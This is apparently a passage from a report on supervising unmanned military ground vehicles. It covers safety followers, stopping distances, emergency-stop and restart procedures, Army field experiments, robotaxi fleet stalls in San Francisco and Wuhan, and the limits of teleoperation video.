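Someone has to spot hazards that the vehicle misses. A person in a following vehicle can see the ground directly and get out to inspect it, while the operator may be much farther away and have to rely on cameras. Breaking Defense reports that the robots at Fort Carson could be up to 2,000 meters from their controllers in open terrain, but that mountains, solid buildings and dense trees could interrupt the radio signal.

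Someone also has to stop the vehicle in time, which requires seeing the hazard early and having a working radio link. A person following a short distance behind is less likely to lose that link than an operator on the other side of a ridge.

Recovery is the hardest job to do remotely. An operator can back the vehicle away from a tree by joystick, but if it is stuck in mud up to its axles, somebody has to bring a winch or a tow vehicle. A recovery crew waiting 2,000 meters away and traveling at 3 meters per second needs 11 minutes to get there. After the XUV trials, Schipani warned that the mission will most likely fail if the vehicle is disabled and nobody intervenes.

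### How far ahead someone has to see the hazard

The minimum distance for stopping a vehicle is:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A vehicle's stopping distance is the distance it covers before its brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 3 m/s², a vehicle moving at 10 m/s stops in 5 + 16.7, or about 22 meters. At 3 m/s, it stops in 1.5 + 1.5, or 3 meters.

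Half a second is a reasonable delay for an automatic stop or for a follower who already has a finger on the button. Someone who must first recognize the hazard and decide what to do may need 2 seconds, as in the last column.

| Speed | Stopping distance, 0.5-second delay | Stopping distance, 2-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s (7 mph) | 3 m | 7.5 m |
| 6 m/s (13 mph) | 9 m | 18 m |
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 22 m | 37 m |
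| 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | 37 m | 57 m |

The XUV's maximum speed in the faster open-country runs was 10 m/s. Even an automatic stop from that speed takes 22 meters, slightly more than the 20 meters within which the vehicle's ladar worked best. If a ditch becomes detectable only at 10 meters, the vehicle has to slow to about 6 m/s to stop short of it. If wet ground reduces braking to 1.5 m/s², the stopping distance from 10 m/s rises to 38 meters.

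These distances start at the front of the robot, so a follower has to see farther. Followers also need a gap to avoid hitting the robot when it stops. If the driver behind reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes as hard as the robot, the gap at 10 m/s must be at least 15 meters. With a gap of 20 meters and a 2-second delay, the follower would have to spot a ditch 57 meters away while the robot blocks part of the view.

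From an eye height of 2 meters, a 60-centimeter ditch at that distance covers about 0.4 milliradians, close to the limit of normal eyesight. At 10 m/s, a safety crew probably can't protect the vehicle from such a ditch unless they already know where it is. At 3 m/s, with a gap of 10 meters, they need to see it from only 17.5 meters, where it looks about ten times as large. Slowing down therefore helps more than moving the crew a few meters closer. It also makes remote supervision more realistic, because the operator has more time to study the video before the vehicle reaches doubtful ground.

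### Followers in the XUV trials and at Fort Hood

In the XUV trials, from about 2003, a manned safety vehicle drove between the XUV and the vehicle carrying its operator. The safety crew followed the XUV, ready to bring it to a controlled stop. In some runs, the driver of the operator's vehicle could also see the XUV and give the operator directions during an intervention. Each of the two test teams used two manned vehicles and at least four people, three of them in the operator's vehicle, to run one robot.

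Schipani counts the operators' interventions but gives no separate figure for stops by the safety crew. The trials are good evidence of how often this robot needed its operator, but much weaker evidence of how often it would have crashed without anyone nearby.

Almost two decades later, the Army still had people follow its robotic vehicles. In August 2022, soldiers from the 1st Squadron, 7th Cavalry tried robotic combat vehicles at Fort Hood, Texas. *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* (Aliotta, 2022), an Army article, reports that the tests were meant to inform decisions about buying such vehicles and adding them to units. They covered different kinds of terrain, obstacle avoidance and firing on the move. Lieutenant Colonel Chris Orlowski, the Army's project manager, said in Defense News' *Stop following me! Army seeks safe path to truly autonomous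 vehicles* that a safety observer followed every vehicle in case of an incident.

Orlowski said that the Army needed to move away from this practice, especially if it wanted to field "provably safe systems". This press account of a panel discussion does not include the number of stops, so readers cannot tell whether the observers prevented accidents or followed vehicles that did not need them.

### Riding inside an unmanned Stryker

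In a six-week experiment at Fort Knox in the summer of 2006, soldiers rode inside a self-driving vehicle instead of following it. The experiment used two Stryker armored vehicles, both able to drive themselves. Erwin reports in *Who's driving?*, a press account, that two soldiers sat in the back of the lead Stryker while it followed a programmed route. They did not drive or control it, and they could see out only through cameras. Patrick Nunez, the Army scientist in charge, called this vehicle "a manned robot". The second Stryker followed with nobody inside.

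Besides watching the road, the soldiers planned reconnaissance routes while icons of enemy fighters appeared on their screens. *Army tests remote warfare, Soldier performance* (John, 2006), an Army news article, quotes an officer as saying that the Army was intentionally overloading the soldiers to see how many tasks they could handle.

*RUX06 Experimental Review for Technology Transfer* (McDowell, Nunez and Novak, 2006) gives preliminary results from what appears to be the same experiment. Eleven soldiers on road marches either drove by camera or let the vehicle drive. When the vehicle drove, they reported less mental demand and detected 75 percent of targets, compared with 70 percent when they drove at a similar speed. They also planned on the move more often, in 50 to 59 percent of cases compared with 23 percent. But in a related trial, autonomous movement slowed the platoon's march.

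The soldiers nevertheless disliked the robotic driver, according to StrategyPage's *Armor* (2006), an unsigned second-hand account. They accepted Strykers with nobody inside but wanted more control over any vehicle that carried them. McDowell and colleagues likewise recommended giving soldiers more potential control over the automation and more insight into what it was about to do.

This reaction makes sense even if the software drives well, because a passenger who sees a ditch in the camera image but can't stop the vehicle can only hope that it has detected the ditch too. Neither John nor McDowell and colleagues mention a safety driver or say whether the passengers could stop the vehicle. The experiment supports giving people aboard some control, but it doesn't establish how safe the ride was.

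### What close following costs

In combat, the most serious drawback of following a robot closely is that it exposes the crew. If a robot scouts a junction where the enemy may be waiting, a weapon that can hit it can usually also hit a crew 20 meters behind. The followers also make the group easier to see and hear, which may defeat the purpose of sending a small robot.

Each safety vehicle needs fuel, maintenance and a driver, and often a second person to watch the robot while the driver watches the ground. If four robots each have a two-person safety crew, they need eight soldiers in addition to the operators. Estimates of how many vehicles one operator can supervise mean little if they leave these people out.

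Followers can also make the vehicle look better than it is. Suppose it finishes 95 of 100 runs, but in ten of those 95 the followers stopped it at the edge of a ditch. Without them, it might have finished only 85. Nearby help also shortens delays. A stop that took three minutes on a test range could take an hour if a recovery crew had to come from the rear. A driver who can see the vehicle can also give the operator directions that would not be available on a distant mission.

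Safety stops can also make the vehicle seem less capable than it is. A nervous crew may stop it before a puddle it could have crossed, and the test record will then include a failure that never happened. Testers should log every safety stop and the reason for it and, when it is safe, check afterwards whether the vehicle could have continued.

### Following for technical reasons or because of the rules

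People may have to follow a vehicle because it can't manage without them, or because nobody has yet approved running it alone. In 2019, a transport unit at Fort Polk, Louisiana, had 30 trucks with software that could make them follow a lead vehicle, but its soldiers still drove them by hand with only the driver-assistance features switched on. Breaking Defense (2019) reports that the Army was seeking safety certification to try the following mode with a person on each truck to take over. The missing approval kept that mode switched off, but the article does not establish that the trucks could have driven safely with empty cabs.

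RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) treats putting a soldier in the driver's seat of each following truck as a "bridging" step. Its other two concepts are a manned lead truck with unmanned followers and a convoy with no crew. The bridging concept gives an army experience with the software, but it leaves a person in every truck, potentially exposed to roadside bombs.

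The way to end close following depends on why the crew is there. If the vehicle can't judge water, the remedy is a better sensor, a lower speed or a route that avoids water. If the safety office requires the crew, engineers need to either produce evidence that the office will accept or protect people in another way, such as closing the range to everyone else. A commander at war may set aside a peacetime rule, but that won't stop the vehicle from getting stuck in mud.

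Most followers are probably there both because a safety rule requires them and because the vehicle still needs them. The XUV's safety crew guarded against accidents with a prototype, as any careful test range would want. But the vehicle also slipped on snow and needed its operator to get past obstacles. At the panel after the Fort Hood tests, Orlowski presented safety as one of the technical barriers to autonomy, so better paperwork alone would not have solved the problem. The log of safety stops helps show which reason matters more. If a crew follows for months on varied ground and none of its stops turns out to have been necessary, the rule is probably the main reason it is still there.

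### What would justify dropping back

The vehicle should be able to detect the worst hazard on the route from beyond its stopping distance, at the planned speed and on ground as slippery as the unit expects. A test result from dry gravel doesn't justify following from farther back on wet clay. If the vehicle can't detect a hazard, such as deep water, the unit needs to route the vehicle around it or have the vehicle halt for a decision.

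Whoever replaces the followers must also be able to stop the vehicle. The unit should measure the whole delay from when a hazard appears in front of the camera to when the brakes act. If that delay is 3 seconds, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s needs about 47 meters to stop. The vehicle must also stop by itself if the link fails. If the followers were there to protect bystanders, the unit needs another way to keep people away from the vehicle.

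Disengagements, a measure used for self-driving cars, could help show whether a vehicle is ready. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators typically judge commercial systems by these unplanned takeovers, in which a person steps in to change what the vehicle is doing. For an off-road vehicle, the most useful figure would be the number of necessary safety stops per mile, because a stop at the edge of a ravine may have saved the vehicle, while a rescue from thick brush just takes time.

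Even a perfect record is weak evidence of safety unless it covers many miles. If a crew follows the vehicle for n miles and never needs to stop it, the true rate of necessary stops could still be as high as about 3/n per mile, with 95 percent confidence. So 150 miles without a necessary stop can't rule out one dangerous error every 50 miles. Showing that such errors happen less than once in 1,000 miles takes about 3,000 miles without one, over similar ground and with the same software. A major software update may mean starting the count again.

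The acceptable rate depends on what the unit can risk losing. The unit may send a cheap supply robot ahead alone after a few days of trials, since the worst likely result is a lost load. It needs far stronger evidence before sending a 12-ton vehicle through a village alone.

The plan must also cover recovery. If nobody can reach the vehicle within the time the mission allows, the commander should decide beforehand whether to abandon it. A sensible start is to increase the following distance in stages on one type of terrain, first moving the safety crew from 20 meters to 100, then replacing it with a recovery crew farther back. At each stage, the unit can check whether hazards went unnoticed or stops came too late.

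### What RACER has shown

RACER is the best-known recent evidence that vehicles can drive themselves across difficult ground. DARPA (2022) set a minimum goal of matching a human driver's off-road speed. The program's fourth experiment, in late 2023, took place in a 15-square-mile area of Texas with ditches and creek crossings. According to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024), the teams had never worked there, had no sensor data from the area and got no practice before the official runs. These conditions tested adaptability much better than repeated laps of a familiar course would. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes two later trials with Army units.

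| Trial | What the vehicles did | Source | Safety crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, Fort Irwin | First runs with nobody in the vehicle | DARPA | Safety operator in a chase vehicle |
| Late 2023, Texas | Over 30 runs and 150 miles at up to 30 mph, some at night | DARPA | Not reported |
| October 2025, Fort Hood | Took part in a minefield-breaching demonstration with a rocket-launched line charge | DARPA | Not reported |
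| November 2025, National Training Center | Long-range reconnaissance in a force-on-force exercise | DARPA | Not reported |
| Mid-October, Fort Knox | Four vehicles searched for targets together | Tom's Hardware, from a DARPA post | Not reported |

At 30 mph, a vehicle with a half-second delay needs 37 meters to stop, nearly twice the best working range of the XUV's ladar. Driving at that speed among ditches suggests progress since 2003, although the Texas figure is a maximum and the vehicles may have slowed near hazards. DARPA credits software that predicts ground it can't yet measure. For example, at the top of a hill, the software can predict that the road continues on the other side, so the vehicle doesn't brake for what might be a drop. This prevents unnecessary stops, but the prediction will be wrong where a flood has washed the road away.

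Stuart Young, who managed the program, said that retraining the software for new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks. For a unit that moves often, this could matter as much as higher speed. The unit would still need a way to check the retrained software before letting the vehicle out of reach.

The 12-ton RACER Heavy Platform has a shorter record than the program's lighter vehicles and would be the hardest to pull out of a ditch. In Texas, it covered more than 30 miles in a route-following mode meant to test its basic controls and collect data, so those miles provide little evidence of how well it avoided obstacles by itself. Two years later, the Army used it in the breaching demonstration, where keeping people away has an obvious benefit because the vehicle carries explosives toward a minefield.

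There is little evidence on how often people had to intervene. DARPA wrote in 2024 that the second phase aimed for higher average speeds with fewer interventions, but it gave no intervention rate for Texas. In a 2026 account, it said that vehicles in the autumn 2025 trials crossed complex terrain without human intervention, but again gave no counts. Tom's Hardware reports that the vehicles drive off-road at least as fast as any human could, but it cites no comparison with human drivers, and the claim closely resembles the goal from 2022.

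All these accounts come from DARPA, which has an interest in the program's success, or from journalists relaying what it said. They don't mention safety crews, but crews may have been present. The accounts are enough to justify trying a greater following distance with RACER vehicles on similar ground, but not removing the safety crew altogether, because nobody has published how often one had to intervene.

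## Stopping the vehicle, taking over and restarting

If nobody follows the vehicle, an operator kilometers away has to stop it, find out why it stopped and restart it. The right procedure depends on why it stopped. A vehicle that stopped because a soldier stepped in front of it can look the same on the operator's screen as one that stopped at a fallen tree, but restarting it too soon could kill the soldier.

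### Four kinds of halt

The table gives a workable set of rules for each kind of halt.

| Halt | Trigger | Who or what can order it | What a restart requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop by a person | Someone sees danger | Anyone with a stop control, without asking permission | Reset of the control, a check that the area is clear, then a separate start command |
| Automatic emergency stop | The radio link is lost for longer than a set limit, or a brake, sensor or computer fails | The vehicle's safety system | A working link or repaired part, a check of the area, then the operator's start command |
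| The vehicle's own halt | The driving software finds no path or needs an answer | The driving software | An answer, a new route or a takeover, though the vehicle may continue by itself if the obstacle moves away |
| Planned halt to change driving mode | The operator switches between autonomy and teleoperation | The operator | Confirmation that the new mode is active, then a command to drive |

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires the stop command to override every other function. Someone has to reset the stop control by hand where it was pressed, and the reset may allow a restart but must not trigger it. The standard wasn't written for combat vehicles, but requiring a reset at the control suits them. If a soldier presses a button on the vehicle's hull, the operator can't clear the stop from her console and drive into someone she can't see. But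 somebody has to walk back to the vehicle to reset it, perhaps under fire.

Another standard, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes between cutting a machine's power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. The controlled stop is usually safer for a vehicle on a slope, because a vehicle that only loses engine power may roll. The brakes also have to hold once the power is off.

According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the "minimal risk condition" in California's rules for self-driving cars is a low-risk operating condition that the car adopts automatically if the driving system fails or a person doesn't respond properly to a request to take over. The definition doesn't mention stopping, and a stopped car is not always at low risk, for example if it halts just past a blind bend.

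A vehicle can also stop because it has finished its instructions. *Experimental Evaluation of Computer-Aided Tele-operation (CATO) and Computer-Aided Robotic Manipulation (CARMAN) Technology* (Pomranky, Cosenzo and colleagues, 2010) describes a 115-pound tracked robot whose operator picks points in the video image. The robot drives through them and stops automatically at the last one. An operator who was busy elsewhere could easily mistake this stop for a fault.

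Any soldier near the vehicle should be able to press the stop button without asking, because a needless stop usually wastes only a few minutes. Only one person should be able to restart the vehicle. If two people can, one may do so while the other is still underneath it clearing a branch.

### Getting the vehicle moving again

Suppose the vehicle halts 300 meters short of the junction while the operator is checking a target alert. She first needs to know why it stopped. If someone pressed the emergency stop, she calls that person on the radio and leaves the vehicle where it is until they answer. If the vehicle couldn't find a path, she can start looking for one.

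Next, the operator turns the camera all the way around, looking for people as well as obstacles, and asks any troops nearby what they can see. The camera may not show the ground beside the wheels, where someone inspecting a stopped vehicle is likely to be. If she can't rule out a person there, she should wait or send somebody to look.

The operator then clears the cause of the stop, which may exist only in the vehicle's software. For example, a truck may have driven away but remain on the vehicle's internal map as an obstacle. Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues, in *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*, describe an aid that let the operator erase this map. Another let the operator shift the planned path when the loss of a satellite signal made the vehicle's reported position jump. They did not test either aid with soldiers. Erasing the map also removes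 real obstacles from it, so the vehicle should scan the ground again before it moves.

After a stop, the operator chooses how to continue. If whatever caused the stop is gone, she can let the software drive. If the vehicle has to squeeze past a tree, teleoperation is probably quicker. If it has already stopped twice at the same place, a new route makes more sense than a third attempt.

Before restarting, the operator should check the vehicle's planned route, because it may turn back toward a waypoint that she has just driven around. She should start slowly and watch the first few meters. If she took over by joystick, she also has to confirm that the software is back in control, or she may look away while neither she nor the software is driving.

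### Returning to the interrupted task

The operator still has an alert to finish checking. The psychologists Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton proposed in 2002 that a suspended goal fades from memory while a person attends to something else, and that cues in the surroundings help bring it back. If the picture she was examining is still on the screen with her last mark on it, she should find her place faster than if she has to search a list.

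Even short interruptions can make people lose their place in a task. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick had people do a computer task with steps in a fixed order. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people went to the wrong step afterwards, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Other kinds of error did not increase.

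The experiment did not involve vehicles, but a restart is also a series of steps. If a target alert appears after the operator has cleared the fault, she may return to the restart believing that she has already checked for people. A checklist on the operator control unit that records each completed step would be more reliable than her memory. The unit could also hold back weaker target alerts until she finishes the restart.

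Warning before an interruption also helps. In a 2003 experiment, Trafton and colleagues found that people who had several seconds to prepare resumed their earlier task faster than people who had none. An operator can't have that time when someone is in front of the vehicle, but if the vehicle has halted under cover because it can't find a path, she can usually take a few seconds to finish handling an alert or note where she left off in her earlier task.

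### Three driving modes at Fort Bliss

The stop to change driving mode looks like the easiest to eliminate. In September 2008, the US Army tested one way to eliminate it at Fort Bliss, Texas, in the final experiment of a four-year program on controlling robots. Alban and colleagues presented the results in 2009.

Thirteen soldiers, all trained as tank crew and on average 24 years old, controlled the XUV, the same type of vehicle as in Schipani's trials. They sat in a modified Stryker that was also moving, with a safety driver at its wheel. The course ran for about 3.3 kilometers on desert roads among dunes, with a speed limit of 16 kilometers per hour. Each soldier completed six missions, two in each of three modes:

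- In teleoperation, the soldier drove the whole course with a joystick and pedals.
- In autonomy with teleoperated takeover, the XUV followed a planned route until the soldier stopped it, switched to teleoperation and drove past a problem. The soldier then switched back.
- In autonomy with a steerable waypoint, the soldier moved a target point 20 to 60 meters ahead of the vehicle, and the software chose a path to it. The vehicle did not have to stop for the soldier to intervene.

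The researchers made sure the soldiers would have to intervene. On the route, they placed barrels that the XUV could detect and traffic cones that were deliberately too low for its laser sensor. Without intervention, the vehicle would have driven into the cones. During each mission, the soldier also had to leave the route, read a sign in a reconnaissance zone and return. About once a minute, the soldier heard a spoken question, such as which way the XUV was heading.

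| Average | Teleoperation | Autonomy with teleoperated takeover | Autonomy with steerable waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission time | 1,004 s | 1,426 s | 1,471 s |
| Time at each obstacle | 19.6 s | 26.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Time halted at each obstacle | 0.02 s | 2.8 s | 0.7 s |
| Time in reconnaissance zone | 184 s | 226 s | 259 s |
| Time halted in reconnaissance zone | 3 s | 27 s | 10 s |
| Distance from ideal path at obstacles | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |

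None of these halts were emergency stops. The steerable waypoint shortened the halts in reconnaissance zones from 27 seconds to 10, as its designers intended. Shorter halts matter for a scout because it is most likely to be near an enemy when it leaves its route to look at something. But missions took about as long as they did with teleoperated takeover, and the difference was not significant.

Autonomy with teleoperated takeover added seven minutes to a mission, but little of that was time spent halted. If each mission had one reconnaissance zone and ten obstacles, the vehicle stood still for an extra 24 seconds in the zone and about 28 seconds in total at the obstacles, which together is less than a minute. Most of the delay must have come from slower driving. Removing every mode-change halt would therefore have reduced the vehicle's exposure but shortened the mission only slightly.

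The soldiers preferred direct control. On a scale from one to ten, they rated teleoperation nine, autonomous driving seven and the steerable waypoint four. All 13 would have used both teleoperation and autonomous driving in the field, but only four would have used the steerable waypoint. They reported more frustration with the waypoint and described "fighting the bot". They also said the vehicle seemed to stop more often to "think" when they used it, although the measured halts were shorter than with teleoperated takeover.

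The course may have made the steerable waypoint look worse than it was. In one section, soldiers had to weave between cones 15 meters apart, but they couldn't place the waypoint less than 20 meters ahead. The waypoint therefore lay beyond the next cone, which the software couldn't detect. This may be one reason the vehicle strayed almost twice as far from the ideal path at obstacles.

The soldiers also had only half a day of training, in a classroom and a vehicle, while Alban and colleagues say a real course would take several weeks. Many did not understand why the vehicle took a different path to the target point than they would have. As tank drivers, they had also learned to keep direct control at all times. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, but the experiment had no better-trained group to test this.

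The soldiers asked for something simpler, the ability to switch to teleoperation without stopping the vehicle. This seems a better goal than a third way of steering. The operator would need to have her hands on the controls and see the vehicle's current speed and steering angle before the software disengages, or the vehicle could swerve.

Soldiers using teleoperated takeover, an autonomous mode, still drove for 53 percent of the time. The researchers chose the obstacles and told the soldiers which mode to use, so that figure doesn't predict how often an operator would take over on an ordinary route. The time freed from driving didn't improve the soldiers' awareness. To answer a question that required a prediction, such as how long the XUV would take to reach the reconnaissance zone, they needed 12.8 seconds with the steerable waypoint, 11.3 with teleoperation and 8.8 with teleoperated takeover.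 Their answers were somewhat less accurate in both autonomous modes, but not significantly so.

### How readily the vehicle should stop

A more sensitive trigger catches danger earlier but causes more needless stops. Suppose that in an hour the radio link drops 20 times for about one second and once for a full minute, and each restart takes two minutes. If the vehicle brakes after half a second without a signal, it stops 21 times and loses 42 minutes to restarts. If it waits two seconds, it stops once. But at 6 m/s, it then travels 12 meters without a link before braking, instead of 3.

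A vehicle moving at 6 m/s travels 12 meters during a two-second loss of signal. This is much more dangerous in teleoperation, where nobody is steering during the loss, than in autonomous driving, where the software still avoids the obstacles it can detect. The vehicle should therefore allow a longer loss of signal before stopping when it is driving itself. A limit in meters also makes more sense than one in seconds, since a vehicle at walking pace doesn't go far in two seconds. A 6-meter limit gives the link one second to recover at 6 m/s and three seconds at 2 m/s.

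Needless stops may also make operators less careful when they restart the vehicle. An operator who has restarted it 20 times after harmless radio dropouts may press the button the next time without looking around. The false alarm studies suggest this danger, although they did not test restarts.

A unit can adjust the link timer, but frequent emergency stops by soldiers need a different remedy, because making soldiers hesitate before pressing a stop button could get someone killed. If they stop the vehicle too often, it is probably driving too close to them or not showing clearly enough where it will go next.

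To set these limits well, a unit needs to know how often each trigger activates and how often the danger was real. The Army experiments described here don't provide these figures. Schipani gave no figure for the safety crew's stops. Alban and colleagues measured halts and listed the number of interventions among their measures, but reported neither that number nor a count of emergency stops. Rates of ordinary halts can't substitute for these counts, because they would treat an XUV waiting at a cone the same as one stopped when it was about to hit a soldier.

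### Slowing, backing up or retracing the route

Stopping is a good default when someone is close to the vehicle or a brake has failed. In other cases, a stationary vehicle may be in more danger than a moving one, for example if it is in view of an enemy or is blocking the only track with other vehicles queuing behind it.

A stopped vehicle may also run out of power. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that driverless taxis idling in holiday gridlock drained their batteries and blocked traffic for hours. A scout vehicle that waits all night with its sensors and computers on could also drain its battery, and the operator then couldn't move it even if the radio link were restored.

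Slowing down is the mildest alternative. A vehicle that loses its link at 6 m/s could drop to 2 m/s and keep going for a set distance. With the half-second delay used earlier, it could then stop for an obstacle in less than 2 meters instead of 9. It would get through many short gaps in radio coverage without stopping. This works only while the sensors and brakes are working properly, and it could take the vehicle deeper into a valley where it has no signal.

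Backing up a few meters, as the XUV did at obstacles, can help a vehicle that has driven into a dead end or has just lost its signal behind a rock. The main risk is hitting a person or a following vehicle that may have moved into the space behind it, since many vehicles have fewer sensors at the rear.

A vehicle that loses its link can retrace its route to a place where the link worked. At 3 m/s, it can go back 270 meters in 90 seconds. But its first pass may have churned soft ground into mud, and an enemy who saw it go by knows where it will return. Retracing is therefore reasonable on a quiet supply route but a poor choice for a scout that may have been seen.

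When the link fails, a vehicle can also leave the route and wait at a safer place. The operator or commander can mark such places on the map before the mission, for example a dip in the ground every few hundred meters. The vehicle then drives to the nearest one it can reach. This needs more planning than an immediate stop, but it lets a person choose the stopping places without time pressure.

The safety system should choose its response according to the fault. Driving to a safe place is dangerous if the brakes are weak, but losing the radio link leaves the rest of the vehicle working. A person's emergency stop should override any response the system chooses.

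### When many vehicles stop at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and driverless taxis operated by Waymo halted across the affected area. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed.

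In a later filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles operated in the area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, totaling at least 53 hours. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo noted that some of the stops happened in ordinary traffic jams rather than at dark signals. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars when it reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The authority also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

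Waymo says the requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. and it suspended service at about 5:55. The city's records suggest that the trouble started earlier and lasted longer. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room at the burning substation soon after 2:20 p.m. Reports of trouble with driverless cars were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., because canceling new rides did not clear the cars already blocking the streets.

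One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, probably mostly on hold. The remote help and the hotline were overloaded at the same time, so people beside a stopped car had no quick way to get it moved.

The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. He said the company could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service sooner. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should require backup remote operations for such failures.

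A team can quickly fall behind when vehicles need help more often. Suppose three people help 100 vehicles and each request takes one minute, so the team can answer 180 requests an hour. If each vehicle drives for an hour between requests, about 100 requests arrive per hour and the team keeps up. If a blackout makes every vehicle need help after five minutes of driving, each one gets help only about once every 33 minutes and drives for five of them. About 85 of the 100 vehicles are then stopped at any moment. Doubling the team would still leave about 70 stopped, and keeping up would take at least 17 people.

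Waymo mainly chose to reduce the number of requests. Its product director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can now tell the whole fleet about an outage, so cars at dark signals don't need to ask. It has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests. Fewer requests mean fewer blocked streets but also fewer human checks at intersections where the software is unsure. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the remote workers used to say no, which Waymo has not reported in these accounts.

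Outsiders can't easily work out a normal rate of stops for comparison. California has required companies to report long stops since its 2024 decision, but Waymo treats its regular figures as confidential and released those for December 20 as an exception. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo also declined to say how many cars each remote worker supervises, according to SFCTA. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, cites an estimate by Cummings that such stalls take about 20 minutes on average to resolve. This figure is second-hand and doesn't show what causes the stalls.

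A lost link seems to have stopped many driverless taxis at the same time in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis halted on the roads. That is about as many vehicles as a small army unit might ever own. Police reported no injuries and gave the cause only as a system failure. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) says that analysts suspected either the cloud connection or the software had triggered a "safe stop".

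A later press account, iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states that the cars stopped where they were, some on major ring roads, because they lost contact with the company's servers. Several rear-end collisions followed, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. According to the same account, a draft national standard completed in June requires such vehicles to use their own software to handle a lost connection. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that China also suspended new robotaxi licenses.

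An army should expect the same problem, because an enemy can jam the radio and cut off every vehicle in an area at once. If the army plans its staffing on the assumption that vehicles break down independently, it will have too few operators when this happens. If the vehicles can slow down, pull aside or return by themselves, most of them won't need an operator immediately.

The order of recovery also matters. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stopped taxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so workers might have to free particular cars first. If five vehicles stop in a column on a narrow track, they may all report the same fault, but only the last can back out. An operator who answers their requests in order of arrival could spend several minutes on a vehicle that is still blocked in. She needs to see the requests on a map, and the unit should decide beforehand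 which vehicles have priority, such as one blocking an ambulance.

People near a stopped vehicle can sometimes recover it without the operator. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a stalled taxi with hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's outside speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control to the firefighters, who move it themselves. Soldiers with the right key or code could take similar local control of a military vehicle, so that a jammed radio doesn't leave it blocking the road. The vehicle would also need protection against an enemy who reaches it first.

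## Giving the operator video and a sense of the terrain

An operator who takes over to get the vehicle past a fallen tree usually sees the ground only through its cameras. A driver on board would also feel the wheels sink and hear branches scrape the hull, and could lean out to check the gap. Better cameras, sound and tilt displays can supply some of this information. How much to give the operator depends on whether she is driving or only supervising, because video good enough to steer by takes up a lot of radio capacity and attention.

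### What a remote driver loses

Chen, Haas and colleagues (2006) reviewed the early evidence in *Human-Robot Interface*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory. A flat picture compresses depth, especially when it comes from a ground robot, whose camera sits lower than an aircraft's. With one camera, the driver has to judge distance from shadows, overlapping objects and objects of known size. In the rubble of the World Trade Center in 2001, where few objects kept their usual shape, operators of rescue robots had trouble judging whether a gap was wide enough for the robot or an obstacle low enough to climb.

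A camera also shows only part of the scene, which researchers call the keyhole effect. Drivers with a narrow view are worse at judging speed, the time to a collision and the start of a sharp bend, and they often begin to turn too early. If they turn too early around a tree, the side of the vehicle can hit the trunk after the tree has left the picture. In a 2001 study, participants were worse at keeping their orientation and identifying objects when they saw a place by video than when they walked through it.

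Without sound or feel, the operator may not know why the vehicle has stopped moving. One robot at the World Trade Center got stuck on a metal rod, and its operator couldn't work out the problem from the video. An operator riding in a moving control vehicle feels that vehicle's motion instead of the robot's. In a demonstration reported in 2003, operators tended to oversteer when their own vehicle turned one way and the robot needed to turn the other.

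An operator who loses the sense of tilt can wreck the vehicle. A camera fixed to the hull tilts with it, so an even slope can look level if there is no horizon, building or tree in view. According to a 1991 report, operators at Sandia National Laboratories rolled vehicles over because they did not realize the vehicles were on a slope until they tipped.

### How many cameras, and where to point them

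Several viewpoints make objects easier to identify, but each time the operator switches cameras, she has to remember what the last one showed, and she may miss a change between the two views. Giving each camera one purpose therefore helps. A rear camera, for example, could come on automatically when she selects reverse.

The forward camera should show part of the vehicle so that the driver can judge where its sides are. In *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs*, Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues placed the camera above the driver's seat of a simulated military truck, and a hook on the hood marked the vehicle's center. A camera far from normal eye height makes positions harder to judge.

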